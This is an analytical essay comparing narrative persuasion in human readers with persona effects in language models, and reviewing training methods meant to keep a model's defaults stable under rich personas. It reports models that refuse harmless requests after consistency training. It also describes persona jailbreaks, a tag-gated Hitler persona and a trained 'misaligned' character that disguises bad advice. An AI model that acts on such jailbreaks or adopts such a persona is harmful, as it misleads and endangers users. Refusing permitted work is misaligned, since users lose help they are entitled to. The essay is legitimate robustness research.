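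Green and Brock tried to induce something like experience-taking with an instruction. In their second and third experiments, they told some students that the mall story would help actors prepare for a role, and asked them to imagine how the characters felt and immerse themselves in the action. The instructions ended with "You are now Joan Mason!" In the third experiment, the men read about a brother called John instead of Joan.

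Students given the actors' instructions reported trying harder to become Joan than those told only to pay attention. On a scale from 0 to 60, the two groups rated their effort at 50 and 36 in the second experiment, and at 47 and 33 in the third. But the instructions had no reliable effect on transportation, beliefs or how much the students liked the characters.

One reason may be that the story was gripping enough that the instruction added little. Another may be that Joan has few opinions for a reader to take on. She is an ordinary student, and the story's lessons about violence and psychiatric patients come from the murder, which every reader read about whether or not they were trying to be her. A fairer test would use a protagonist whose convictions differ sharply from the reader's, and would measure those convictions as well as the effort to become the character.

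*Empowering Stories* comes closer to measuring a change in the self. It reports that transportation into stories with strong protagonists increases readers' belief in their control over their own lives. The readers took on some of the character's outlook but applied it to themselves. A reader who feels more capable after a story about a determined heroine hasn't adopted her name or her past, and most people would welcome that change.

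## Whether the human findings carry over to language models

Readers of the story about the murder at the mall become somewhat more inclined to think malls are dangerous, although the story never argues that they are. Similarly, a list of harmless facts about Hitler, none of them political opinions, may lead a model to answer political questions as he would. In both cases, the material weakens the expression of a disposition without arguing against it. This is the best reason to take the analogy between readers and models seriously, and it doesn't require them to work in the same way.

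### Two kinds of evidence

The experiments themselves have much less in common. Psychologists usually give people the same story and compare them by how absorbed they were. Researchers who study models vary the amount of text and have no measure of absorption. A model could fill in Green and Brock's questionnaire, but its ratings would be more generated text and might not describe anything that happened while it processed the story. The amount of text can't stand in for absorption either, since the longest stories were among the least absorbing for people.

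Psychologists also measure what people believe after they finish the story, sometimes months later. Persona experiments measure what a model does while the description is still in its context. Fine-tuning is a closer counterpart to a lasting change in a reader. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples stood by false claims 56% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Models that were only playing historical figures backed down much more readily.

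The effects on people and models also differ in size. Suppose people hold a belief when their leaning towards it passes a cut-off, that these leanings follow a bell curve, and that 2% of people are past the cut-off. A story that shifts everyone's leaning by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the average effect of a story compared with none, would raise that share to 4%. By contrast, six facts about Hitler were enough to make Llama claim to be him half the time. But a name is easier to change than a belief, and a small average effect could hide a few readers who change their minds abruptly. The weak correlation between absorption and resistance compares different readers, so it can't show whether any one reader has a threshold.

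The proposed mechanisms differ even more. Absorption is thought to make readers less critical of a story, while a richer description is thought to give a model more evidence for a character. Presenting the same information in different forms is one way to separate these explanations, because absorption depends heavily on how a story is told.

### Stories placed before a choice

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, applied the idea of transportation to models. They gave ten models stories about violence, betrayal or mistreatment, then asked standard multiple-choice questions about whether actions were morally wrong. They treated the models' accuracy without a story as the default. After first-person accounts of killings, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B's from 53% to 39%. First-person stories generally lowered accuracy more than third-person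 versions of the same events, as one would expect if identifying with a narrator mattered.

The direction of the errors fits the analogy less well. GPT and DeepSeek models became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, but Mistral-7B and some others became stricter and condemned harmless everyday behaviour. A persuasive story should move most of its audience in the same direction. Yu and colleagues also treat the occasional rise in accuracy as interference, so they would have counted almost any change as support for their conclusion. They compared the stories with no text, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from having a long, upsetting passage in the context, whether or not it tells a story.

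Cooperation games allow a cleaner test because the story and the choice can be about different things. In *The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), groups of four Llama agents played five rounds of a public goods game. Each round, agents could contribute up to ten tokens each to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each token returned only 0.375 to the agent who contributed it, but the group earned the most if everyone contributed. Agents that had all received the same story about teamwork contributed more than agents given nonsense stories or told to maximise their own reward. When agents in a group had different stories, the selfish ones earned the most.

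However, the prompt introduced each story with "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", which is close to an instruction to act on the moral, so the experiment can't show what a story does by itself. Großmann and colleagues also point out that the teamwork stories are full of words about teamwork, and don't regard the results as evidence of human-like priming.

A few sentences can have a large effect even without a plot. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents contributed about 65% of their money after sentences suggesting unity and about 30% after sentences suggesting proportionality. When the task was called the "Teamwork Game", contributions fell from 75% in the first round to 55% in the fifth. The paper attributes the decline to priming that fades, as it does in people. But people's contributions usually fall over rounds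 of this game anyway, so the decline may have little to do with the name.

The strongest evidence that how a situation is told affects a model's judgement comes from moral dilemmas. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how four models judged several versions of 2,939 dilemmas. For one category of verdict, retelling the dilemma from another point of view reversed the judgement 42% of the time, while superficial edits and attempts at persuasion each did so about 9% of the time. The change in point of view may have this effect because models tend to side with whoever is speaking, which wouldn't require anything like absorption.

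### The same person as a story or a list

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) compared life stories with lists of traits as ways to simulate survey respondents. They asked base models to "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person life stories. They matched these to real people in three national surveys by age, education and similar traits. They then had a model answer the survey questions when prompted with a matched story, a short biography assembled from the person's traits, or a list of questions and answers about those traits.

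Some version of the life stories came closest to the spread of real answers in five of the six combinations of survey and model. In the sixth, the short biography did better. The life stories' advantage was often small. They also contained childhoods, jobs and opinions that the lists lacked, so the result can't show whether the story form or the extra information helped.

Later studies made the stories longer. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) generated them as interviews in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* and found that simulated answers matched real ones more closely as the average length rose from 598 to 2,107 words. Removing contradictory or irrelevant passages reduced the remaining mismatch by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans. Both explanations predict this improvement, because a coherent life story might be more absorbing and is also better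 evidence for one particular person.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how money was shared rather than opinions. In one experiment with people, Democrats gave their own side 0.66 more than the other side, and Republicans gave 0.65 more. A Qwen model given lists of traits produced gaps of 1.66 for Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans. With long backstories, the gaps were 0.72 and 0.73, closer to the human results. The advantage of backstories was less consistent in other models and games. The method is now established enough that a survey platform, *Anamnesis* (2026), generates and matches backstories automatically.

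All these experiments used base models, because the researchers wanted to avoid the single helpful voice that post-training produces. That is sensible for simulating the public, but it means the results provide little evidence about trained defaults.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, came closest to changing only the form of a persona description. They gave post-trained models the same 65 pieces of information about each of 522 Koreans, either as survey answers or as a biography. The models predicted whether each person would attend a concert or an exhibition and how much they would pay. GPT-4o got every prediction right for about 21 people when given the survey answers and for one person when given the biographies. The other two models also did better with the survey answers, but on individual questions the gaps were small and sometimes favoured the biographies.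 Overall, the biographies gave the models no general advantage over survey answers containing the same facts.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with much richer material in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to a national survey from different parts of this material.

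| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Age, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview with 80% removed at random | 67.1% |
| The interview as bullet points | 68.7% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and the people gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Turning a two-hour account of someone's life into bullet points lowered the score by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the benefit came from the information rather than the person's way of telling it.

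This study also compares predictions with the model's default answers, which earlier work on rich profiles did not do. For 200 people, the researchers asked the model the same questions with no information about the person. Predictions based on demographic facts agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person's answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the predictions moved away from the generic answers, agreeing with them 64% of the time, and towards the person's own, agreeing with those 73% of the time.

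The interviews didn't make the simulated people more like real people in every task. In games with real money, their choices were closer than real people's to the one that earned the most, and the interviews didn't reduce this tendency at all. If this tendency is one of the model's defaults, 6,500 words of autobiography didn't override it.

### What a model may lack

The most serious objection to the analogy is that nobody has shown that a model has a critical process for a story to suspend. The obvious place to look for one is the model's written reasoning. *Echoing* (2025), which examines agents that slip into each other's roles during conversation, found that their reasoning rarely included any check on whether a reply suited the assigned role. This could mean that the agents had stopped objecting, as a reader might, or equally that they never object to roles in the first place. Green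 and Brock had the same difficulty because hardly any of their readers wrote down a rebuttal. The agents' reasoning also often looked like a justification added after the decision. If it was, counting objections would reveal little about how the agents decided.

In a more suggestive result, Yu and colleagues found that after the negative stories, models more often excused questionable actions by appealing to circumstances or to how the world works. This might be weakened scrutiny, or the models might have been continuing in the cynical manner of the text they had just processed.

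If criticism weakens a persona's effect, making a model reason before it answers should weaken it too. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning tended to lower the scores of 17 models on four role-playing tests but raised them on two others. The paper attributes the lower scores to divided attention and a drift towards formal prose, neither of which involves the model objecting to the character.

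Models also seem to respond to fiction differently than people do. Green and Brock's readers were influenced about equally by a story whether they thought it was news or fiction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a truth probe on a Gemma model, then replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness. The probe's ratings reversed for questions on that subject, with false answers now rated as true, but stayed much the same for basic science. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

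This is good evidence that taking part in a conversation differs from processing a story for a model, but it doesn't test the effect of the fiction label, because the conversation contained replies in the model's own turns and the story did not. A fair comparison with the human experiments would use the same text and change only the label.

Even inside a story, a model's usual caution seems to limit what its character does. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and compared each character's decisions with those the same model made without the persona. In three out of four decisions, the model's default was already acceptable for the character. When the two differed, the model held back where the character would have pressed on.

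The effects of persona descriptions and stories also seem to differ in how long they last. The agent called Paul began to treat Paul as somebody else soon after its software stopped sending his description, whereas the modest advantage of stories over other messages lasted about two months in people. A model may also represent the persona as a part it has been asked to play, as the dispute over the Hitler facts suggested, but a reader absorbed in a story hasn't agreed to pretend that malls are dangerous.

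### An experiment that would test the analogy

Existing studies vary a description's form, length or information, but rarely keep the other two fixed. They also tend to measure either a model's behaviour or its reasoning, not both. A better experiment would use an invented person, so that the model couldn't recognise a name. She might be a retired harbour pilot who thinks people must keep a promise even when keeping it hurts someone. Thirty facts about her life would imply this belief without stating it. Researchers would first test the model without a persona to confirm that it normally disagrees with her.

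Researchers would write the facts as a list, a third-person biography and a first-person story, each at about 600, 1,200 and 4,800 tokens. The longer versions would add words but no facts. Researchers would also pad the shortest version of each with neutral text to match the lengths of the longer ones, and use only neutral text in some runs. They would check that people could answer the same factual questions from every version. Another version would keep the story's sentences but scramble its events, to help separate the effect of plot from that of vocabulary.

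In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave models three investigations with the same structure but different settings: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft. The setting explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how models gathered information as their assigned personality did. Personalities carried over between settings mainly when their descriptions used words for specific actions, for example by stating a preference for conversation. Replacing those words with abstract ones reduced the consistency of one such personality by 95%. All versions of the pilot's life should therefore use the same action words, and the test dilemmas should come from several settings, most of them unrelated to harbours.

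After reading each version, the model would answer questions about its identity and respond to dilemmas about promises. Judges who didn't know which version it had received would count the objections in its reasoning, separating objections to the role from objections to the pilot's values. The model would then answer the same questions in a fresh conversation without the text, to confirm that any change had disappeared.

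| Account | Same facts, different form | Same facts, more words | Objections in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption suspends criticism | The first-person story changes values most, and scrambling it removes much of the advantage | Matters only if the longer story is more absorbing | Fewest with the intact story, where values also change most |
| Facts accumulate as evidence | Little difference | Little difference, although new facts would matter | No separate effect of story form |
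| A short cue sets the role | No difference once the role is clear | No difference | The reasoning treats the task as playing a part, whatever the form |
| Training sets the limit | Identity may change, but values stay near the default | No difference | Objections to her values persist in every version |

An advantage for the first-person story wouldn't by itself show that absorption was the cause, because the narrator's way of speaking is also evidence about who she is. If the scrambled version, which keeps most of that evidence, worked as well as the intact story, absorption would be an unlikely explanation. If the intact story worked better and produced fewer objections, researchers could insert an objection at the start of the model's reasoning and see whether its usual answers returned. They could also insert a neutral sentence of the same length to check whether the objection itself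 made the difference.

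## What training could do to keep the defaults in place

Persona robustness training is meant to keep chosen defaults in place whatever persona the context supplies. A developer who gave a model the harbour pilot's life story would want it to pick up her memories and turns of phrase, and might not mind if it argued her side about promises, but would object strongly if another biography led the model to explain how to poison someone. A model that refused to play anyone would keep every default, but it would be useless for fiction, language practice or a shop assistant with its own name. The training should therefore make the protected defaults hold under a rich persona while still letting everything else change when someone asks.

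### What developers want to protect

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and the documents suggest different ways of deciding what a persona may change.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, such as the ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction, rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users follow, in that order. Some of the Spec's own defaults have developer or user authority, and only an explicit instruction can change them. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

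Each level implies a different relationship between the amount of persona context and the model's behaviour, although OpenAI doesn't put it that way. Persona context should change behaviour covered by a guideline, and more context may well change it more. A user-level default should hold however long the biography gets, but give way as soon as a user or developer explicitly asks. Behaviour covered by a root rule should stay the same however much persona context is added.

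The ranking also covers the first-person facts that made models claim to be Hitler. The models received these facts as "assistant" messages, which developers can supply even though the model never wrote them. Under the 2025 Spec, a model's own earlier messages have no authority and shouldn't influence how it interprets higher-level principles, so thirty-two such messages have no more authority than one. They may still indicate what the user wants, which is a reason to change the voice but not the root rules.

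OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it revised the Spec in October 2026 because models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, with guidelines still open to implicit override. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under a new section on context, preferences a model infers from context must never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, and a request made once shouldn't become a standing preference. For example, a user who asked for one recipe in a pirate's voice shouldn't get that voice again the next week. These rules are a target, since OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

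Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on ranking. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and wants its model Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out most rules itself. Applied to personas, this would mean that the same values guide every part the model plays, including parts nobody foresaw. Values are harder to test case by case than rules, but they may cover requests that no rule mentions. Tang's team warned about such requests when they argued that a villain is most dangerous on questions that fit his story.

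Mowshowitz thinks the revision widened the gap between the two companies. OpenAI cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious when it dropped most of its style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The distinction matters because a persona may change anything the developer classes as style. If kindness is style, a model playing a cruel pirate captain can drop it, but if kindness is a value, training should preserve some of it even in that role.

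### Training a character into the weights

Companies have published few details of how they train a model's character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method and its data in *Open Character Training*. They used it to give 11 characters to each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters include sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, and a "misaligned" one that disguises bad advice as help. Here the new character is the trained default, and the context is used to try to bring back the ordinary assistant.

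The method has three stages.

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
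3. The small model, now partly in character, writes about itself. It answers ten questions, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers train it once through these 12,000 texts.

In the third stage, the model adds details that aren't in the constitution. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

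The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of answers. Apart from some smaller terms that the researchers added for stability and better generalisation, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(chosen) − change in log p(rejected)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), each change is relative to the model before training, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the in-character answer by 10 and lowers that of the ordinary answer by 10, the loss falls to 0.13. So DPO acts directly on the log odds of one kind of answer against the other, the same scale that the belief dynamics formula uses. And because the small model sees these prompts without any persona context, the most direct effect should be on the starting point, not on how strongly the model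 responds to context.

To test whether the characters would last, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to stop role-playing. One instruction was to ignore any notion of role-play and answer in a way that feels true to the model's real identity. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. The researchers also ran the test on models that got their character only from a system prompt, and on models whose activations they steered.

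Prompted characters often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Steered characters did much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most robust on average, and adding the self-written texts made them more robust than the second stage alone did.

The comparison between prompted and trained models is less even than it looks. A model prompted to be sarcastic and later told to stop is arguably doing its job if it stops. A model trained to be sarcastic may have no other "real identity" to return to, so the same instruction could amount to a request for more sarcasm. The researchers hypothesized that a deeply learned character changes how the model behaves when it isn't role-playing, and the result is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence that the trained character would withstand a detailed biography of somebody else. The classifier also had to choose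 among the 11 characters, none of which is the ordinary assistant, so a bland reply from the loving model could still count as loving.

A second test gave the trained model a little contrary context. The original model, before character training, answered the first question. The trained model then received that exchange and the request "Tell me more." The F1 scores below (maximum 1) measure how well the classifier recognised the trained character in the follow-up.

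| Model | After the second stage | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

One assistant-like reply moved the partly trained models some way back towards the assistant and had much less effect on the fully trained ones. But one reply is very little exposure. This test stops at the second round, whereas the Gaston persona had a hundred rounds in which to fade.

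The training mostly changed the models' manner. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in a single line. The sarcastic, poetic, casual, loving and protective versions also refused, each in its own style. Developers want this combination of a new voice and the old refusal, but the evidence is one published example from models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

### When training outweighs the context

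The same method produced the misaligned character. After that training, Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 45.9% to 34.1%. The method presumably makes bad defaults durable as well as good ones.

Berczi and colleagues tested this in their February work by reversing the Hitler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 harmless facts and examined the model after each of five passes through the data (epochs). They then filled the context with answers that only an AI assistant would give, such as that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no physical form, and measured how much of the lost alignment came back.

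After two epochs, the model claimed to be Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary facts recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it claimed to be Hitler 99% of the time, and the contrary facts recovered only 14%. For example, if the alignment score had dropped from 90 to 50, recovering 68% of the loss would raise it to about 77, while recovering 14% would raise it to about 56.

This is the clearest case so far of training outweighing context, and the character the model kept was a dictator. The researchers suggest that after enough training, the model's prior becomes so concentrated that examples in the context no longer shift it.

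A simpler account may be enough. Even if both models responded to context equally, the same evidence could undo most of the persona in one and very little in the other. This can be shown by using the identity rates as a rough guide to alignment. In log odds, 71% is 0.9 and 99% is 4.6. To reduce the 71% by about two-thirds, to 23%, the contrary facts must lower the log odds by 2.1. The same reduction would take 4.6 to 2.5, which is a probability of 92%. The rate would then fall by only 7% of its original value, or by 13% if the true rate after five epochs was 98%. If this account is right, more contrary facts might have dislodged the five-epoch Hitler as well.

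These experiments also suggest that the format of the training data matters. After one or two epochs, the first 4 to 8 contrary facts made the model claim to be Hitler more often. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and brought out the persona before the content could counteract it.

The gated model was meant to identify as Hitler only when a pair of tags appeared. Contrary facts presented with the tags cut the rate at which it did so from 60% to zero, but the same kind of facts without the tags raised it to 72%. The model seems to have kept separate estimates of its identity with and without the tags, so evidence about one didn't carry over to the other. Developers should probably worry about the same separation in good defaults. A refusal trained only on chat-style questions may not hold in a film script or a long coding log.

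### Moving the threshold or flattening the curve

In the belief dynamics formula, how long a default lasts depends on the starting point b and on γ, the weight of each piece of persona context. Training could change either. The table shows the probability of the persona's answer in the same illustrative set-up as before, with log odds equal to b plus γ times the square root of the number of examples.

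| Number of examples | Before training (b = −4, γ = 1) | Lower starting point (b = −8, γ = 1) | Half the response to context (b = −4, γ = 0.5) | No response to context (b = −4, γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

A lower starting point and a weaker response both move the threshold from 16 examples to 64, but neither protects the default by 256 examples. Of the three changes, only a flat curve protects it at any number of examples, because each example adds nothing. A default could also survive if the total evidence levelled off before reaching the threshold, as the conformity experiments suggested it might.

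In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training delayed the effect of very long prompts but did not prevent it.

A flat curve can still be too high, though. The model in the last column gives the persona's answer 2% of the time at every dose, including zero. If that answer is a recipe for poison, the developer needs to lower the rate as well as keep it flat.

A threshold beyond the longest prompt a model accepts would protect the defaults as well as an infinite one only if every piece of persona context had equal weight. In the Voldemort experiments, a few words outweighed dozens of facts. A developer who relies on a high threshold therefore has to know what the most powerful short prompt does, as well as the longest one.

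It is also hard to tell from existing results which of the two changes training has made. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved after 32 facts, so it could have a distant threshold or a nearly flat curve, and only larger doses would show which. Activation capping is meant to produce a flat curve by enforcing the same minimum whatever the context contains, but it is applied while the model is running. To have the same effect, training would need to reduce the difference that the context makes.

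### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training is one way to help keep the defaults in place. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions at Google DeepMind. Both versions pair a "clean" prompt, which is a plain question or request, with a "wrapped" prompt, which adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak.

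The first version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's words.

1. The model, as it stands, answers the clean prompt.
2. The researchers put that answer after the wrapped prompt.
3. They train the model once through these examples, so that it learns to answer the wrapped prompt as it had answered the clean one.

Nobody has to write the right answers, because the model has already given them.

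The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's activations. It minimises

loss = average of ‖h_new(wrapped) − h_old(clean)‖²

where h_new is the activations of the model in training and h_old those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the run of tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Before any training, the researchers copied the clean activations into a small Gemma model as it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. They attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the suggestion while it wrote its answer, after the copying had stopped. So even a perfect match on the prompt might leave some slope in the curve.

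Training moderately reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Gemma 2 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 70% of the time before training, 80% after BCT and 82% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86% and gained at most 3 percentage points.

The jailbreak results showed a larger change. For each model, the researchers collected between 830 and 1,330 examples in which it refused a plainly stated harmful request but answered the wrapped version. They then tested the trained models on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied at the following rates:

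| Training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated compliance on the first set, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. ACT reduced harmful compliance less, but it also caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. The harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. The trade-off also differs between models. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut compliance on ClearHarm from 76% to 11%, left XSTest unchanged, and lowered the WildJailbreak result by 8 points.

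Some of the wrappers were personas. In one, the model had to play a cocky, confident Quora user who never turns down a question, and was asked how to extract an ingredient of the drug MDMA. After BCT, Gemini dropped the persona and refused as an AI assistant. After ACT, it began "Alright, pay attention, folks" and stayed in character, but gave no instructions. Someone building a pirate captain persona would want the second kind of reply. Irpan and colleagues report that models trained with ACT more often avoided requests in this way. However, their scores combine role-play with other jailbreaks, and they didn't vary how detailed the personas were. Their results therefore can't show whether either method reduces the effect of a richer persona description on the model's defaults.

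It isn't surprising that BCT loses the voice, since the target answer comes from a prompt with no Quora user in it and the training rewards the model for ignoring him. That is fine for a jailbreak, where the persona exists only to get round a refusal. But a persona is usually relevant to the answer, and a model trained this way on ordinary questions would learn to answer them all as the assistant.

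Developers could adapt the method by having the model first decide from the clean prompt whether to help, then write its answer or refusal in the persona's voice. Training on these responses would teach the model to base its decision on the request and its wording on the persona. The data would also need plenty of harmless requests with ordinary in-character answers, so that the model didn't learn to treat every persona as an attempt to trick it.

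### What robustness costs

Preference training made it harder for the OLMo model that Jun and colleagues tested to play immoral characters, and training aimed at robustness would probably make it harder still. But crime writers need convincing murderers, so the defaults that can be protected with the least harm to fiction are narrow ones, such as refusing practical help with a poisoning. These leave a character free to threaten and lie within the story.

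It may be hard to protect one trait without changing others. Maiya and colleagues compared about 150 traits before and after character training. They gave a model two traits, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge infer its choice from the reply. Their constitutions list only the behaviour they wanted, yet training also suppressed the opposite traits. The misaligned character, for instance, became more argumentative and less remorseful. Traits seem to change together, so training a model to stay kind in every role may also make it less convincing when it plays a bully.

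If a model learned to react to how dangerous a persona sounds, it would also refuse too often when playing harmless characters, such as a toxicologist or a retired bomb-disposal officer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless prompts to the training data would fix these excess refusals. This is standard practice and will probably help, but they tested their methods without it.

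People who simulate public opinion need a model's values to change with the persona. If a model keeps its developer's values whoever it is playing, its simulated voters will have different names and jobs but nearly the same opinions. Character training also made different models more alike. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. A pollster who checked a result on all three would therefore get little independent confirmation. Moon's team avoided the problem by using base models, which may remain the best option for this work.

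The effect on general ability seems smaller. Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned character lowered scores noticeably on five standard tests. But their figures also show that Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points with the loving character and with one meant to be candid and ethical, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than 10 points.

The most serious drawback is that training can entrench a default that was wrong. Consistency training teaches the model to repeat whatever it does with the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain harmful request, and they warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. It is easy to filter for refusals of obviously harmful requests, but not to filter out a political lean or an outdated belief about a medicine. A model trained to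 ignore context on such subjects would also ignore a user who had better information.

Developers also revise the defaults they want. OpenAI rewrote much of its Spec within a year, and a model trained firmly on the old version would still follow policies OpenAI had dropped. Consistency training makes updating easier because it uses the model's current answers as targets, so nobody has to maintain a separate set. Outdated targets can also make a model less capable. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy with answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 90% to 66%. Training on its own answers kept accuracy at 89%. The results for jailbreaks were more mixed. Training on refusals from the previous version of Gemini left the model answering more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than training on fresh refusals did (87.5%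 against 73.1%), but also complying with more of the harmful ClearHarm requests (11.2% against 2.9%).

### A test that would show success

A convincing test would compare one model before and after robustness training, using personas with many more facts than any in the training data. If the training used personas of up to 16 facts, the test might use 0, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The 44 historical figures that Gautam and colleagues assembled for their work on consistency training would be a good start, since nearly half of them are harmless. The test would also need personas of ordinary people who disagree with the assistant, and the strongest short prompts, such as a villain's name with an instruction to answer in character.

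| Measure as the dose rises | Training only moved the threshold | Training flattened the right curve | The model learned to ignore personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and voice | Change as before | Change as before | Stay with the assistant |
| Practical help with harm | Starts later, then rises | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |
| Harmless requests | In-character answers | In-character answers | Assistant's answers or refusals |

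Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the last two columns, so the test must also include the voice and the harmless requests.

They can't reliably separate the first two either. At 16 examples, the model with the lower starting point in the earlier table still has only a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer, so 50 trials would produce none about two times in five. Yet its log odds are already halfway to the threshold. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities should instead measure the log odds of a fixed harmful reply against a fixed in-character refusal at every dose. If training flattened the curve, the log odds will stay level. If it only moved the threshold, they will start lower and climb as steeply as before.

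The test would again need neutral text of the same length as a control. The facts should also appear in several formats, including the user's messages, the model's own turns and a continuous story, because the gated Hitler model showed how completely a persona can depend on a pair of tags.

The last experiment would be to change a protected default on purpose. Researchers would pick a default that training had made impossible to override through context, retrain the model on the opposite behaviour, and count how many examples it took. Developers need that number to be small in case they later find that the default was a mistake.
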